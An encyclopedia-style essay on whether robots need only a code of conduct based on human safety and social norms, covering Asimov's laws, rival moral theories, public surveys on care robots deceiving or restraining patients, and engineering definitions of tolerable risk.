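# Robot ethics as a code of conduct based on human safety and social norms

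## What the position claims

Robot ethics is the branch of applied ethics that covers how robots should behave, what their makers and users owe to others, and whether anyone owes anything to the robots. Several roboticists and philosophers have argued for parts of the view that a robot with a specific job in a specific place does not need a settled moral theory, meaning a general account of what makes actions right or wrong. On this view, the robot needs a code of conduct, a stated set of rules for what it must, may and must not do in that place. The rules should keep people safe, which in engineering means free from risk that is not tolerable. They should also make the robot follow local social norms, the rules that people in a group follow because they expect others to follow them and think others expect the same of them.

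A hospital robot might carry medicines, blood samples and instruments between wards. One such robot, Moxi, delivered and retrieved instruments and specimens on a COVID-19 ward (Tamir, 2025, *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*). The robot has to pass patients in the corridor, some of them on crutches or pushing a drip stand, and wait at doors while a bed comes through. It also has to refuse some requests, for example when a visitor asks it to open the morphine drawer. Human porters manage all this every day without a finished theory of ethics, which is much of the position's appeal.

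### Three subjects under one name

"Ethics in robotics" covers at least three subjects, which Asaro (2006) separated in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*: the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. A rule that slows a hospital delivery robot near a person on crutches belongs to the first subject. The manufacturer's duty to test the brakes and the hospital's duty to tell patients about the robot's camera belong to the second. The question of whether a porter who kicks the robot wrongs anyone besides its owner belongs to the third. On this third subject, Bryson argues in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* that people have an obligation not to build AI to which they would have obligations.

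The view that a code of conduct is enough concerns the robot's own behaviour. The terms can be confusing, because Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, uses "robot ethics" for the ethics of humans and "machine ethics" for the ethics of robots. Tamir describes roboethics as a code of conduct that developers and implementers follow so that robots will behave acceptably. The duty is therefore on people, though the behaviour is the robot's. Asaro prefers to treat all three subjects in one framework, since a robot and the people around it form a "socio-technical system" and responsibility has to fall somewhere within it. That is a good reason to consider the people too, but one can still ask whether a given set of rules for the robot is any good.

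Professional codes for roboticists are the easiest to confuse with this position, because they too are lists of rules about robots. Riek and Howard, in *A Code of Ethics for the Human-Robot Interaction Profession* (2014), wrote one for researchers, designers, engineers, product managers and marketers. Its "prime directive" is respect for human persons. Its specific principles require, among other things, obvious kill switches where reasonable design allows, decision paths that a court could reconstruct afterwards, and the avoidance of racist, sexist and ableist designs. These are instructions for the people who design a robot, and the robot itself cannot follow them. Riek and Howard deliberately leave aside the question of what ethical capacities a robot should have, but one sentence of the directive does concern the robot's own conduct. The robot should behave at least as respectfully towards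 people as a human would, so far as that is feasible. Someone would still have to turn this standard into specific rules for places such as corridors and doorways.

Robin Murphy and David Woods, whom Tamir quotes, took a similar position. They complained that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots "ignore the legal and professional responsibility of those who design and deploy them". The first law they proposed instead applies to humans, who may not deploy a robot unless the people and the robot, working together, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. UK RAS Network's *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* likewise advises designers and operators, and aims to be pragmatic rather than philosophical.

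A robot can have good rules of its own while the people running it break any decent professional code, as when a hospital uses a robot with a worn-out bumper sensor. A code for the robot also doesn't shift responsibility to the machine. Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, insists in Robohub's *why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* that humans are always responsible for a robot's good behaviour, whether or not the robot has explicit ethical rules.

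### What a moral theory would have the robot weigh

Three families of moral theory dominate the discussion, and Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, matches each with a programming technique.

According to consequentialism, an action's rightness depends entirely on its consequences. Under utilitarianism, the best-known version, people should produce the most good, counting everyone's good and not just their own. A consequentialist designer would have the delivery robot estimate, for each route and speed, how much a late antibiotic would harm one patient and how likely the robot would be to knock over another patient while hurrying past. The robot would then choose the option with the best expected total. Game theory provides the mathematics for these calculations, although Kuipers points out that its players usually maximise only their own payoff.

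Deontology is the study of duty, and describes ethics in terms of obligations and prohibitions. A deontological designer would give the robot constraints that it must not break, however much time breaking them would save, such as never opening the drug drawer for an unauthorised person and never telling a patient something false. Rules and constraints are standard tools in AI, so the programming is comparatively easy, but it is harder to say where the duties come from.

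Virtue ethics starts from the character of exemplary people and how they handle particular problems. Aristotle compared the virtues to skills like carpentry, which become automatic with practice. A designer following this approach would ask what a careful and considerate porter does at a crowded door. Kuipers suggests using case-based reasoning, in which a program retrieves a similar past situation and adapts the action that worked.

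These approaches would give the same result for much of what the robot does, such as avoiding collisions with patients. They differ on other choices the hospital has to make, such as what face to give the robot. A humanlike face with a range of expressions can make patients more trusting and more willing to cooperate with their care. It can also lead a confused patient to believe that the machine is fond of them. Tamir reports that some critics reject such deception on grounds of duty, even when the patient benefits, while others judge it by its results and accept it if it leaves the patient better off and betrays no trust.

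### Asimov's laws

The best-known code of conduct for robots is Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from his short story "Runaround" (1942). The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the others. Tamir calls the laws the prototype for later principles of roboethics, which typically centre on safety, obedience and self-preservation.

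Asimov's Laws are attractive because they are ranked. A designer who gives a robot several rules must say which one wins, and Asimov seems to have done so, but his stories are largely about how this fails. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury receives a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Because the robot is expensive, its builders have strengthened its Third Law, which tells it to protect itself. At a certain distance from the pool, the weak order and the strong self-protection balance exactly, and the robot runs in circles while the men who need the selenium run out of time. In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they wish to hear and hurts them worse. Kuipers concludes that a duty that looks straightforward can prove complex and ambiguous once someone tries to apply it.

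A hospital delivery robot that strictly followed the First Law's ban on allowing harm through inaction would abandon its blood samples every time a patient stood up unsteadily. Under the Second Law, it would obey a visitor as readily as a nurse, provided it foresaw no injury. Asaro opens his paper with a robot that receives conflicting orders from two people, and asks whether it should obey its owner, the more powerful of the two, or the one with the more ethical request. The Three Laws don't answer this. They also don't require manners, so a robot that cuts sharply across the path of an elderly patient without touching or endangering her breaks none of them. Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, objects instead that these are "laws for slaves" and unsuitable for the robots people should want.

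Asimov's three laws are therefore a poor code for a hospital ward, but other codes need not be. Most of these faults come from trying to cover all robots in all places with three sentences, and a hospital can write more specific rules, such as a list of who may open which drawer.

### Three claims

The position contains three claims, and it is easy to refute one of them and suppose that the others have gone with it.

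The definitional claim is that "ethics", when applied to a robot's behaviour, is only a name for the robot's code of conduct. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) contains an example of this usage, a demonstration in which the researchers took Asimov's laws as a "test code of ethics" while granting that the laws have obvious shortcomings. In this usage, a robot can have a code of ethics that everyone involved thinks is bad.

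Many people will find this too low a standard. A writer for Elektor Magazine, a trade publication, doubted that a robot deserves to be called ethical merely because somebody programmed it to rank one action above another. The philosopher James Moor, in Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, draws a distinction that clarifies this doubt. An implicit ethical agent has good behaviour built in; Winfield's example is the blunt plastic knife that comes with an airline meal. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor thinks only the explicit kind acts *from* ethics, and not merely according to it. If this is right, and the delivery robot is closer to the plastic knife, the hospital should call the robot well-behaved instead of ethical. The rules in its code would not have to change,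 and whether they are adequate would still be an open question.

The practical claim is that a code of safety and social norms is good enough to govern a robot in a given setting while moral theory stays unsettled. This can be true of one robot and doubtful of another in the same building, depending on what each has to decide. Asaro describes a hospital robot that dispenses drugs. When there are enough drugs, it can serve people in the order they arrive. If drugs run low in an epidemic, it may have to weigh one patient's need against another's, a matter of justice on which, as Asaro observes, reasonable people often disagree. A robot that takes sealed boxes to fixed addresses doesn't face this problem, but it would if it were given authority to decide which ward gets the last box.

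A code of conduct can also fail because its rules are badly drafted. Suppose a robot waits at a door exactly as its code requires and blocks a resuscitation team. If this happens often, the code is not good enough. But a person could accept that and still believe that perfect conduct for a robot would consist of safety and good manners, properly spelled out.

The substantive claim, which is much stronger than the practical one, is that right conduct for a robot consists in *nothing more* than safety and conformity to social norms. Suppose the porters on a hospital ward have always delivered to private patients first, and the delays are short and put nobody at intolerable risk. A robot that copies this custom is safe and does what everyone there expects. Anyone who thinks it still treats the other patients unfairly has rejected the substantive claim. The practical claim may survive, because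 the managers can remove the custom from the robot's code, as they might forbid it to a new porter, without first agreeing on a theory of why unfairness is wrong. However, they will have used some standard other than custom to judge it.

If the substantive claim were true, it would support the practical claim, because a complete code of safety and norms would leave nothing out and would only need to be drafted competently. But the success of a modest code in a hospital corridor is hardly evidence about what right conduct consists in.

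### Who argues for what

The work that supports this position does not come from a single school of thought, and some of the writers would be surprised to be grouped together.

Winfield links ethics to safety. He told the engineering magazine Create Digital that his ethical robots, which act to keep a person out of danger, are "kind of 'safety plus'". In Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), he conceded that a robot with part of Asimov's code would probably not satisfy a moral philosopher, but argued that it might still increase its users' trust. This is close to the practical claim, but Create Digital also reports that a "moral health check" on the robots found a form of consequentialist ethics in them, which suggests that a safety rule can introduce a moral theory whether or not anyone has argued for it. Winfield also later came to doubt that designers should put ethical decision-making into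 safety-critical robots at all, because unscrupulous people might tamper with it.

Malle and Scheutz, in *Learning How to Behave*, hold that robots in social roles need moral competence if they are to be safe, acceptable and trustworthy. Norms are one of five elements of that competence, alongside a moral vocabulary and the abilities to judge, act and communicate morally, so a list of rules alone would not be enough. Kuipers regards ethics as shared knowledge that helps members of a society trust one another, but he denies that this is all ethics does. In e-HAIL's *Beyond Asimov*, he says that no simple, fixed set of mechanical rules will ensure ethical behaviour. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a design framework for humanoid robots, combines avoiding harm with politeness and deference to human norms. It also includes dignity and candour about the robot's limitations, which goes somewhat beyond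 safety and social norms.

Asaro comes closest to stating the practical claim outright. He argues that people should want a robot ethic primarily to prevent harm, and only secondarily to resolve moral dilemmas or moral theories. Designers can start from legal responsibility without waiting to learn which theory is right. But he does not support the substantive claim. He writes that building a hospital's existing policies into a robot means "enforcing a particular morality through the robot", and people may challenge that morality and hold the hospital and the manufacturer accountable for it.

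## The argument from disagreement among moral theorists

Asaro's advice to start from legal responsibility, without waiting to learn which moral theory is right, relies on an argument that several roboticists and philosophers use in part. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Moral theorists disagree about what makes actions right, and they have no agreed way to settle it.
2. Robots need rules now.
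3. In a given setting, people agree more about what a robot should do than about why it should do it.
4. A code built on that agreement is enough for that setting.

The practical conclusion is that the robot can do without a settled moral theory. Someone could accept the first three premises and still reject the last, since everyone on a ward might agree on a code that leaves out something important. Whether the code has such a gap depends on what safety and social norms cover. The first three premises are easier to check, and some of the evidence poses problems for the argument.

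### How deep the disagreement goes

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a survey to which they invited 7,685 professional philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries. Of the 1,785 who completed it in the autumn of 2020, 37.0 per cent accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32.1 per cent deontology and 30.6 per cent consequentialism. Respondents could endorse more than one theory. The shares who endorsed only one were 25.0 per cent for virtue ethics, 19.7 per cent for deontology and 21.4 per cent for consequentialism. Another 18.2 per cent gave some other answer.

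No theory came near a majority, and there is little sign of movement towards one. Among philosophers who had also answered in 2009, most positions across the survey gained or lost less than two percentage points. These are net figures, so some people may have changed their views in opposite directions, but Bourget and Chalmers think the figures fit the common impression that philosophers seldom change their views.

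Philosophers also have no independent test to settle their disagreements. An astronomer whose theory predicts an eclipse on the wrong day has to give something up, but a utilitarian who is told that the theory would permit a useful lie can reply that the lie is permissible. Bourget and Chalmers think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, so they do not offer a view's popularity as evidence that it is true.

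A correct moral theory could exist even though humanity is very far from embracing one, as Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner point out in *A Metaethical Reflection*. Premise 1 therefore gives a designer a reason not to wait for philosophers to agree, but it doesn't show that no theory is correct. A hospital manager who is a convinced Kantian can accept the premise without contradiction.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) argues that even if philosophers agreed on a moral theory, an engineer would still have trouble using it. Moral theories assume a human agent who already has "considered judgements", meaning common-sense agreements about what is good or bad in particular cases. A machine has none of these unless somebody supplies them. The paper mentions a problem called Cake or Death, in which an artificial agent is unsure whether the ethical thing is to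 kill people or to bake them a cake. Moral philosophers would find this question too obvious to study, but an engineer may have to address it. The paper asks philosophers for a minimal theory that identifies the judgements a particular class of machine cannot do without, which is already some way towards a code of conduct.

In 2009, the philosopher Ryan Tonkens raised a different difficulty when he challenged machine ethicists to find a moral framework that engineers can build into a machine and that also permits them to build that machine. He tried Kant's ethics, then a leading candidate, and concluded that it fails. For Kant, a moral agent must be free, and nobody may treat a rational being merely as a means. A machine that cannot depart from its programmed duties isn't free. If it were nevertheless rational enough to count as a moral agent, its makers would be manufacturing a moral agent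 as a tool, which Kant's ethics forbids.

Other theories face the same test, and some may pass it. A utilitarian has to ask whether building the machine does more good than the alternatives, and it could. But Tonkens's challenge concerns artificial moral agents, machines meant to reason about moral questions themselves. A delivery robot that follows a hospital's list of rules isn't meant to do that, so the challenge mostly doesn't apply to it. This gives a designer one more reason to prefer the list.

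### Why designers do not wait

In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), each contributor speaks individually, and two give reasons for haste. Byford points to driverless cars and other machines that have to act faster than a person could take over. He thinks it is already too late to keep autonomous systems out of ethical decisions. Poulsen expects that a worldwide shortage of carers will make machines with some ethical discretion necessary in healthcare.

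Premise 2 is hard to deny for a robot that is already in use, because leaving out a rule does not make the robot neutral. If a patient refuses the tablets it brings her, the robot will do something, even if it only rolls away, and its programmers will have either chosen that response or let it happen by accident.

The premise does not show that the robot should be in the corridor. Fossa, another contributor to the same paper, observes that if a task requires moral agency when a human does it, giving the task to an autonomous machine also gives the machine the moral role. The time to object is when the hospital decides what to automate. If managers cannot agree on what a robot should do when a patient refuses a tablet, they can leave the medicine round to the nurses and have the robot carry linen.

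If rules are needed soon, that also favours robots that follow a code over robots that reason morally like humans, because a code can be ready in time. Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner distinguish several things that programming ethics into a robot might mean, including making it operate safely, making it obey formal laws or codes, and making it reason morally as a human would. They think it may be justifiable to program robots to follow laws and codes, but that there are currently too many concerns to deploy one that tries to reason like a human.

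### What people agree on

Colin Allen, a philosopher who has written on machine morality, thinks philosophers give a misleading picture of how much people disagree about ethics. In an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), he says that philosophers gravitate to hard cases because those cases test theories against intuitions. He finds a surprising amount of agreement on practical ethics, where utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists can all agree that it is bad to stab the stranger in the next seat on a train.

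The philosophers' survey partly supports him. The same population that split three ways on theory largely agreed that abortion in the first trimester is permissible (81.7 per cent) and that capital punishment is impermissible (75.1 per cent). They were much less united on eating animals, with 48.0 per cent accepting eating meat, 26.5 per cent favouring vegetarianism and 18.4 per cent veganism. A question with two answers will usually produce a bigger leading share than a question with three, whatever people think, but the 82 to 13 split on abortion is still far from even.

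For robots, the most direct evidence comes from a 2020 study in which Vanderelst and Willems took the role of developers who needed rules for a care robot. They described a patient, Annie, who refuses her prescribed medicine. In each of eight versions of the story, she would develop a different non-fatal condition as a result, ranging from almost trivial to very disabling. The researchers listed twelve things the robot might do. Six affected her privacy, such as recording the refusal or informing her doctor, and six affected her autonomy, from asking again to physically restraining her. They recruited Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and kept 223 of 304 responses after checking for attention and location.

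Respondents first ranked the actions by how badly each violated Annie's privacy or autonomy. Kendall's W, a standard measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.37 for privacy and 0.64 for autonomy. Respondents then marked which actions were permissible in each version. For about half of the 96 combinations of action and condition, more than 75 per cent of respondents gave the same answer.

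Vanderelst and Willems extracted five rules from these areas of agreement. The robot should always ask Annie again. It should never restrain her, whatever the illness. It should do something if she risks an episode of acute schizophrenia. When the condition is severe, it should record her decision and tell her doctor or someone she trusts. It should not constrain her autonomy when the condition is milder.

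Five usable rules is a decent result for one online questionnaire, and a programmer could implement them without knowing any moral theory. But respondents split on small breaches of privacy when the illness was mild, and on the most invasive breaches when it was severe. They also split on how far a robot may restrict a patient who faces severe depression or advanced Parkinson's disease. A nurse would hesitate over these decisions too. Agreement did not rise when the analysis accounted for how each person had ranked the actions, so people were not merely differing over how intrusive each action was. Vanderelst and Willems suspect that respondents imagined the robot's missing details differently, and they expect more agreement about a real robot in a known place. That is plausible, but their survey could not test it. Few of their respondents worked in healthcare, and a rule can meet the 75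 per cent threshold even if nearly a quarter of people object to it.

They also did not ask for reasons, so their numbers measure only agreement on what to do, whereas Premise 3 compares that with agreement on why.

### Same verdict, different reasons

A group at Georgia Tech and Penn State has questioned both ordinary adults and ethics experts in a series of surveys about lying. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) gave both groups two situations. In one, an instructor teaching an older adult to sort pills into an organiser could offer false encouragement when the sorting goes badly. In the other, an adult playing a board game with a child could lose on purpose or let the child cheat. The ordinary adults gave their own opinions, while the experts worked out what particular moral theories would recommend.

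For the pill-sorting task, experts applying most of the theories were wary of deception when the learner was performing badly, and so were the ordinary adults. Utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, virtue ethics and the ethics of care, which starts from relationships and dependence, are supposed to be rivals. One should not read too much into this agreement, since the experts may not have held the theories they applied, but it is the pattern that premise 3 predicts.

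Cruz, Chen and colleagues, in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, followed this up in early 2023 with three online surveys, each with about 80 usable respondents. They added a swimming lesson, in which the teacher falsely promises to catch a child who jumps into the deep end, and a version of the board game with an older opponent. The deceiver was a human in the first survey and a robot in the other two. In the third, respondents also watched videos of the robot in every scenario except the swimming lesson.

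| Share of answers opposing deception | Human, text | Robot, text | Robot, video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill-sorting, older adult | 76% | 86% | 77% |
| Swimming lesson, child | 71% | 82% | 67% (text only) |
| Board game, older adult | 38% | 40% | 48% |
| Board game, child | 29% | 49% | 49% |

Among those who rejected all deception by the robot in the text version of the pill task, 60.7 per cent mentioned that mistakes with pills can harm or kill, and 37.7 per cent said that a robot must always tell the truth. Some gave both reasons. The first reason is consequentialist and the second deontological, but both lead to the same rule. In the swimming lesson, the reasons were more evenly spread: 33.3 per cent feared that the child would stop trusting robots or teachers, 31.6 per cent mentioned the danger, and 31.6 per cent said that lying is wrong.

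The reasons were also less stable than the verdicts. With the video, 77 per cent of answers still opposed deception in the pill task, but the share of objectors who said that robots should never lie dropped from 37.7 to 4.3 per cent. The two groups had different respondents, and the researchers had to sort free-text answers into categories, so the exact size of the drop means little. The drop does suggest that people's stated reasons are a less stable basis for designing a robot than their verdicts.

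In the board game, by contrast, three of the four results for robots are close to an even split. People were also more willing to let an adult lose to a child on purpose than to let a robot do so (71 per cent against 51), so a designer cannot simply copy the norms that hold between humans. Borenstein, Cruz and colleagues (2023), in *From HHI to HRI*, call it largely an open question whether lessons about how people should treat each other carry over to robots.

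Risk alone may not explain when people agree and when they differ. Cruz and colleagues warn that their scenarios differ in more than risk. In *What Should a Robot Do?*, Rogers, Webber and colleagues (2024) also found agreement in high-risk cases and divergence in low-risk ones, but they were comparing people with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Since the models learn from human writing, this is hardly independent confirmation of the pattern. People can also unite against a fairly harmless lie. QUT, an Australian university, reports from a 2024 study that only 27.1 per cent of respondents accepted a lie that a robot told to connect with its human co-workers, although one respondent protested that it wasn't harming anyone.

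Specialists can also review a robot's rules without first declaring a moral theory. For *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), four academics judged whether each draft rule for an assistive care robot was correct and would prevent or reduce unethical behaviour. They proposed changes, and one of them further refined a rule that had come out of the review. This shows that the procedure is workable, but it is weak evidence of wider agreement because all four had published on the same method of writing such rules.

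So premise 3 holds for much of what a care robot does, and the evidence for it is best where the robot might cause serious harm. But it does not hold for everything in a given setting. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) reviews the literature on only one kind of robot in one kind of place, yet it ends with a list of unsettled questions, including who should decide for people with cognitive impairments and when a robot may act without consent to protect someone.

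### Ordinary people or experts

If robot ethics is to be based on agreement, someone has to decide whose agreement counts. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* presents the case against relying on either the views of ethics experts or those of ordinary adults, which the project calls "folk morality".

Folk morality is an unreliable guide because a common practice can be wrong. Most drivers exceed the speed limit on highways, but it doesn't follow that they should. (The larger worry, that a whole community's norms may be bad, is an objection to premise 4.) Relying on ethics experts raises other problems. Philosophers have wondered since Socrates whether expertise in ethics exists and, if so, how to recognise it. The project settled for philosophy professors who teach ethics, which the researchers admit is imperfect. A professor who knows Kant well may know nothing about how a frightened patient reacts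 to a machine. Experts also disagree with one another, as premise 1 requires.

The paper suggests looking for actions that both ordinary people and experts approve of, since these are more likely to be ethically appropriate. When there are none, the robot could do something that at least some people would find reasonable, provided that little is at stake. The researchers also recommend narrow, well-defined situations, such as whether a robot may deceive an opponent in a board game. That seems sensible as a research strategy, and narrow questions are easier to program, but people do not always find them easier to agree on. The researchers' own later surveys found people almost evenly divided on the board game question.

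### Three models of agreement without a shared theory

Philosophers and lawyers had explained how people can agree on rules without agreeing on the reasons for them long before anyone wanted to apply the idea to robots.

The political philosopher John Rawls called his version an *overlapping consensus*. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked how a free society could be stable when its citizens hold incompatible religious and moral doctrines. He answered that they can all endorse the same political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own doctrine. A Catholic and an atheist may both support freedom of conscience, the Catholic because faith must be voluntary and the atheist because people should run their own lives. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which each side would break as soon as it grew strong enough, because each party to an overlapping consensus has its own moral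 reasons to keep the agreement.

Similarly, people with different moral views could agree that a care robot must never restrain a patient. A Kantian sees restraint as an insult to the patient's dignity, a utilitarian expects it to cause injuries and fear, and an experienced nurse may just think it a rotten way to treat somebody. None of them will want to drop the rule next year. However, Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, and he did not claim that citizens would also agree on how a robot should deliver medication.

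In the 1990s the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described *incompletely theorized agreements*, in which people accept a result, and perhaps a modest principle to explain it, without agreeing on anything deeper. Judges on the same court do this routinely. They may agree that an employer broke the law while disagreeing about what makes discrimination wrong, and they write an opinion that leaves those views out. Rawls's citizens agree on abstract principles, whereas Sunstein's judges often agree on the particular case, which is closer to the position of a hospital committee drafting rules for a robot. However, an agreement without a theory gives little guidance in new situations. Judges can wait for the next case and argue again, but a robot in a situation the committee did not foresee has to act or stop.

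In medicine, the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four mid-level principles in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979): respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. These are more specific than a moral theory and more general than a hospital ward's rules. Beauchamp leaned towards utilitarianism and Childress towards deontology, so their book shows that people can share principles without sharing a theory. Stephen Toulmin, who worked with an American national commission on medical research in the 1970s, noticed that the commissioners mostly agreed on particular recommendations but gave different reasons for them.

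The four principles identify the conflict that Annie's refusal creates, but they do not rank its two sides. Respect for her autonomy favours leaving her alone, while concern for her welfare favours telling the doctor. Beauchamp and Childress expected clinicians to specify the principles for each case and weigh them with judgement. Someone writing a code for a robot has to do most of that weighing in advance, and may find that people who accept the principles agree only on their names.

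### Other responses to the same disagreement

A designer can accept that theorists disagree without limiting a robot's ethics to a code of safety and norms. Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, write in Poulsen and colleagues that they would keep humans in the loop in cases where "the ethics is not agreed upon". They would let machines act on ethical decisions where there is consensus and leave the rest to people.

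They have a program learn the agreed part from examples. As Charisi and colleagues describe it, each example pairs a more ethical action with a less ethical one. Each action has whole-number scores for how much it involves features such as harm, benefit and respect for autonomy, positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent. In Annie's case, informing the doctor might score +2 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, while accepting her refusal might score −2 and +1. From many such comparisons, the program derives a general principle about which combinations of scores to prefer.

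This is close to the practical claim, but with a stricter test for what goes into the machine. It has two weaknesses. A principle learned from agreed cases will also produce answers in cases where there is no agreement, so the programmers need some way to tell when the robot is facing one. It also requires an available human, which is easy enough on a ward with a nurse nearby but does not help with Byford's driverless car. Poulsen's related proposal, "limited moral freedom", lets a care robot adapt its decisions to a patient's values, but only within situations that its designers have fixed beforehand.

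The philosopher Derek Leben, by contrast, chooses a theory. In *Ethics for Robots* (2019), he argues that morality evolved to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested creatures, and that some solutions are objectively better than others, much as some bridges are. He thinks the best solution is Rawls's version of contractarianism, on which fair principles are those that people would accept if they did not know which position in society they would occupy. Leben derives from it the *maximin* principle, on which the right action is the one whose worst outcome for anyone is the least bad.

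Suppose a robot has one dose of a scarce medicine and can either give it all to one patient or divide it between two. Giving it all to one leaves the patients at 90 and 20 on some scale of health, while dividing it leaves both at 40. A utilitarian robot would compare the totals, 110 against 80, and give the whole dose to one patient. A robot following maximin would compare the worst-off patients, 20 against 40, and divide the dose. Maximin gives a definite answer, which is what a programmer wants.

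Leben criticizes anyone who would avoid the choice. He compares a robot that is a "sampler platter" of moral intuitions and principles to the man in Plato's *Republic* whose competing desires push him about because nothing governs them all. The criticism applies directly to a code assembled from surveys. One majority might want the robot to tell the doctor when a condition is severe, and another might want it to keep any secret a patient asks it to keep. The robot cannot follow both rules when a patient asks it to keep a severe condition secret from the doctor.

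But consistency is easy to achieve if one may pick any theory, and most people will not accept Leben's. Critics of Rawls, notably the economist John Harsanyi in 1975, objected that maximin lets a tiny gain for the worst-off outweigh an enormous loss for somebody else. For example, it ranks outcomes of 22 and 21 above outcomes of 90 and 20. Philosophers therefore also disagree about Leben's way of settling the disagreement in premise 1. Leben replies to general doubts about his account of morality by inviting sceptics to read the book as "cooperation for robots" instead, but this gives a hospital whose staff doubt the theory no moral reason to adopt it.

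A third group would have the designer hedge against choosing the wrong theory. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord treat uncertainty between moral theories rather like uncertainty about the weather. Where the theories' ratings can be compared on a common numerical scale, the designer multiplies each theory's rating of an action by the probability that the theory is right, then adds up the results. Suppose the designer of the robot that could praise a poor attempt at pill-sorting gives consequentialism and deontology a probability of 0.5 each, and honesty scores 0 under both. The white lie scores +2 under consequentialism, because it keeps the patient practising, and −10 under deontology. Its total is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4, which is lower than the 0 for honesty, so the robot should be honest.

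The result depends on the −10. If the deontologist's disapproval is worth only −1 on the consequentialist's scale, the sum becomes +0.5 and the robot should lie. Neither theory provides a way to convert its values into the other's, which philosophers who work on moral uncertainty call the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. The probabilities are no easier to find. One could take them from the survey of philosophers, but Bourget and Chalmers decline to treat their percentages as a guide to the truth. The method may help a committee notice that a proposed rule is terrible according to one serious theory and only slightly useful according to another, but a robot would need numbers that nobody has to run it as a program.

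### Whether disagreement about norms undoes the argument

If disagreement is a reason to set moral theory aside, it looks like a reason to set norms aside too, because people also disagree about norms. Borenstein, Arkin and Wagner see a profound lack of consensus on what is right even within a specific group, culture or context. Their example is parents, some strict and some lenient, who would want a robot to treat their children quite differently. The split over the board game suggests that they are right about the lack of consensus.

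Disagreement about norms differs, however, from disagreement among moral theorists. A hospital can settle on a norm without proving that it is true. If half the staff want the robot to knock before it enters a room and half think this disturbs sleeping patients, the ward manager can pick one rule. The losing side will mostly accept it, because they care more about having a shared rule than about which rule it is. A manager cannot settle whether consequentialism is true, but the ward can run without an answer. Disagreement about norms is also only partial. Vanderelst and Willems could identify the combinations people agreed on and those they did not, and this gives a designer something to work with. Two theorists may disagree about the justification of every rule in a code without wanting to change any of them.

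This answer works best for minor matters. Someone who thinks a robot wrongs Annie by reporting her refusal will not be reassured that a committee had to choose something. When people disagree about a serious matter, a code cannot rest on agreement, so the argument from disagreement does not support it. The honest course is then to take the decision away from the robot or give the robot a different job, which is closer to the Andersons' approach.

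When Vanderelst and Willems invited people to take part in their survey, they wrote that widely varying answers would suggest that robots "might need substantial tuning by the user before deployment". User tuning is a good solution for the board game, since a parent can decide whether the robot lets a child win. It is less satisfactory in Annie's case, because her daughter may well be the one who adjusts the settings, while the privacy at stake is Annie's.

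## Human safety: what it covers and whether it is enough

Users may not adjust the safety part of a robot's code of conduct. Annie's daughter might reasonably choose how often the robot reminds her mother to take a tablet, but nobody would let her set how hard it may bump into people. Safety also seems to be the part that depends least on moral opinion, although some has got into its definitions. Engineers have defined it, committees have written standards for it, and much of it is specified in metres and seconds.

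### What "safe" means to an engineer

The usual definitions of harm, hazard and risk come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for committees that draft safety standards. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a heavy delivery robot moving through a hospital. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people encounter the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and whether people can then avoid or limit the harm. For example, a porter encounters the robot more often than a patient on crutches does, but can move out of its way more easily.

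The ISO/IEC guide defines *safety* as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and *tolerable risk* as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". So the definition of safety already refers to values. This is not new, since Electropedia, an online dictionary of electrical engineering, has a 2013 entry for *tolerable risk* with nearly the same wording, taken from the guide's 1999 edition. ISO/IEC confirmed the current edition in July 2025.

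Besides society's values, ISO/IEC mention the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, its suitability for its purpose, and cost. They do not explain how a committee should find out what a society values, or what to do if people disagree. Suppose halving the delivery robot's speed would prevent one broken hip every five years and delay every delivery by four minutes. Engineers can estimate both figures, but they cannot determine by measuring the robot whether the slower speed is worth it. ISO/IEC also ask committees to review the tolerable level of risk when new technology makes improvements affordable, so a robot that was safe ten years ago may no longer be, even if the robot itself has not changed.

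Designers first identify who will use the machine or be affected by it, including vulnerable people. They consider its intended use and any misuse they can reasonably foresee, such as a child riding on the delivery robot. They then list the hazards, estimate each risk, and reduce it until it is tolerable. They should start with the design, for example by making the robot light and rounding its edges, and then add guards and protective devices, such as a bumper that stops the motors. Warnings, such as a "keep clear" sign for patients, come last and are no substitute for safer design.

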